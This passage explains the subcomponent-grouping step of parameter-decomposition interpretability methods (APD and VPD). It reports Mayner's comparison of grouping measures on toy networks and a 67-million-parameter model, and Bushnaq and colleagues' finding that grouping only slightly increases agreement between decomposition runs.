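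As in APD, the researcher has to choose α. With 10,000 groups, setting α to 6.6 merges two equally common subcomponents if each is important on more than half the tokens where the other is. Setting it to 60 raises the threshold to 90%. Bushnaq and colleagues offer this kind of calculation only as a rough guide.

The random choice in step 3 helps the algorithm escape poor solutions, but it also means that two runs of the grouping step could give different groups even from identical subcomponents. At the setting used, the best merger has only an 18% chance of being picked, and there is a 63% chance that the pick is one of the best five.

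The informal experiment by Mayner mentioned earlier compared ten ways to measure which subcomponents belong together, using 20 decompositions of toy networks. A score of 1 means that the groups match the mechanisms perfectly, and 0 is chance:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Important together, importances not rounded | 0.99 |
| Important together, rounded at 0.1 | 0.98 |
| Important together, rounded at 0.01 | 0.76 |
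| K-FAC, a measure that uses gradients and activations | 0.25 |
| Fisher cosine, based on output gradients | −0.01 |

The 0.01 threshold, the default in VPD's grouping step, did noticeably worse than 0.1 or no rounding. The near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because a mechanism in these toy networks consists of the parts that handle one input feature, and those parts are important together almost by definition. Mayner also gave each method the correct number of groups, which nobody knows for a language model. On 27 artificial decompositions built with known groups, measures of joint importance did no better than chance, while Fisher cosine scored 0.36.

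Mayner then tested three of the measures on the 67-million-parameter model, divided into 1,024 groups. Groups based on joint importance preserved the model's predictions best. For "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", the selected joint-importance groups restored almost all of the model's preference for "her" when everything else was off, while the K-FAC groups restored almost none of it. But the joint-importance groups also disturbed unrelated predictions more, so they may be broader than the mechanisms they are meant to capture.

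These tests compare ways of grouping one decomposition, so they don't show whether separate decompositions lead to the same groups. Bushnaq and colleagues measured this and found that grouping raised the average best similarity between VPD runs only from 0.28 to 0.32. If the runs had mostly found the same mechanisms but divided them differently, correct grouping should have raised the similarity much more. Either the grouping step doesn't yet recover whole mechanisms, or the runs divide the network into different ones.
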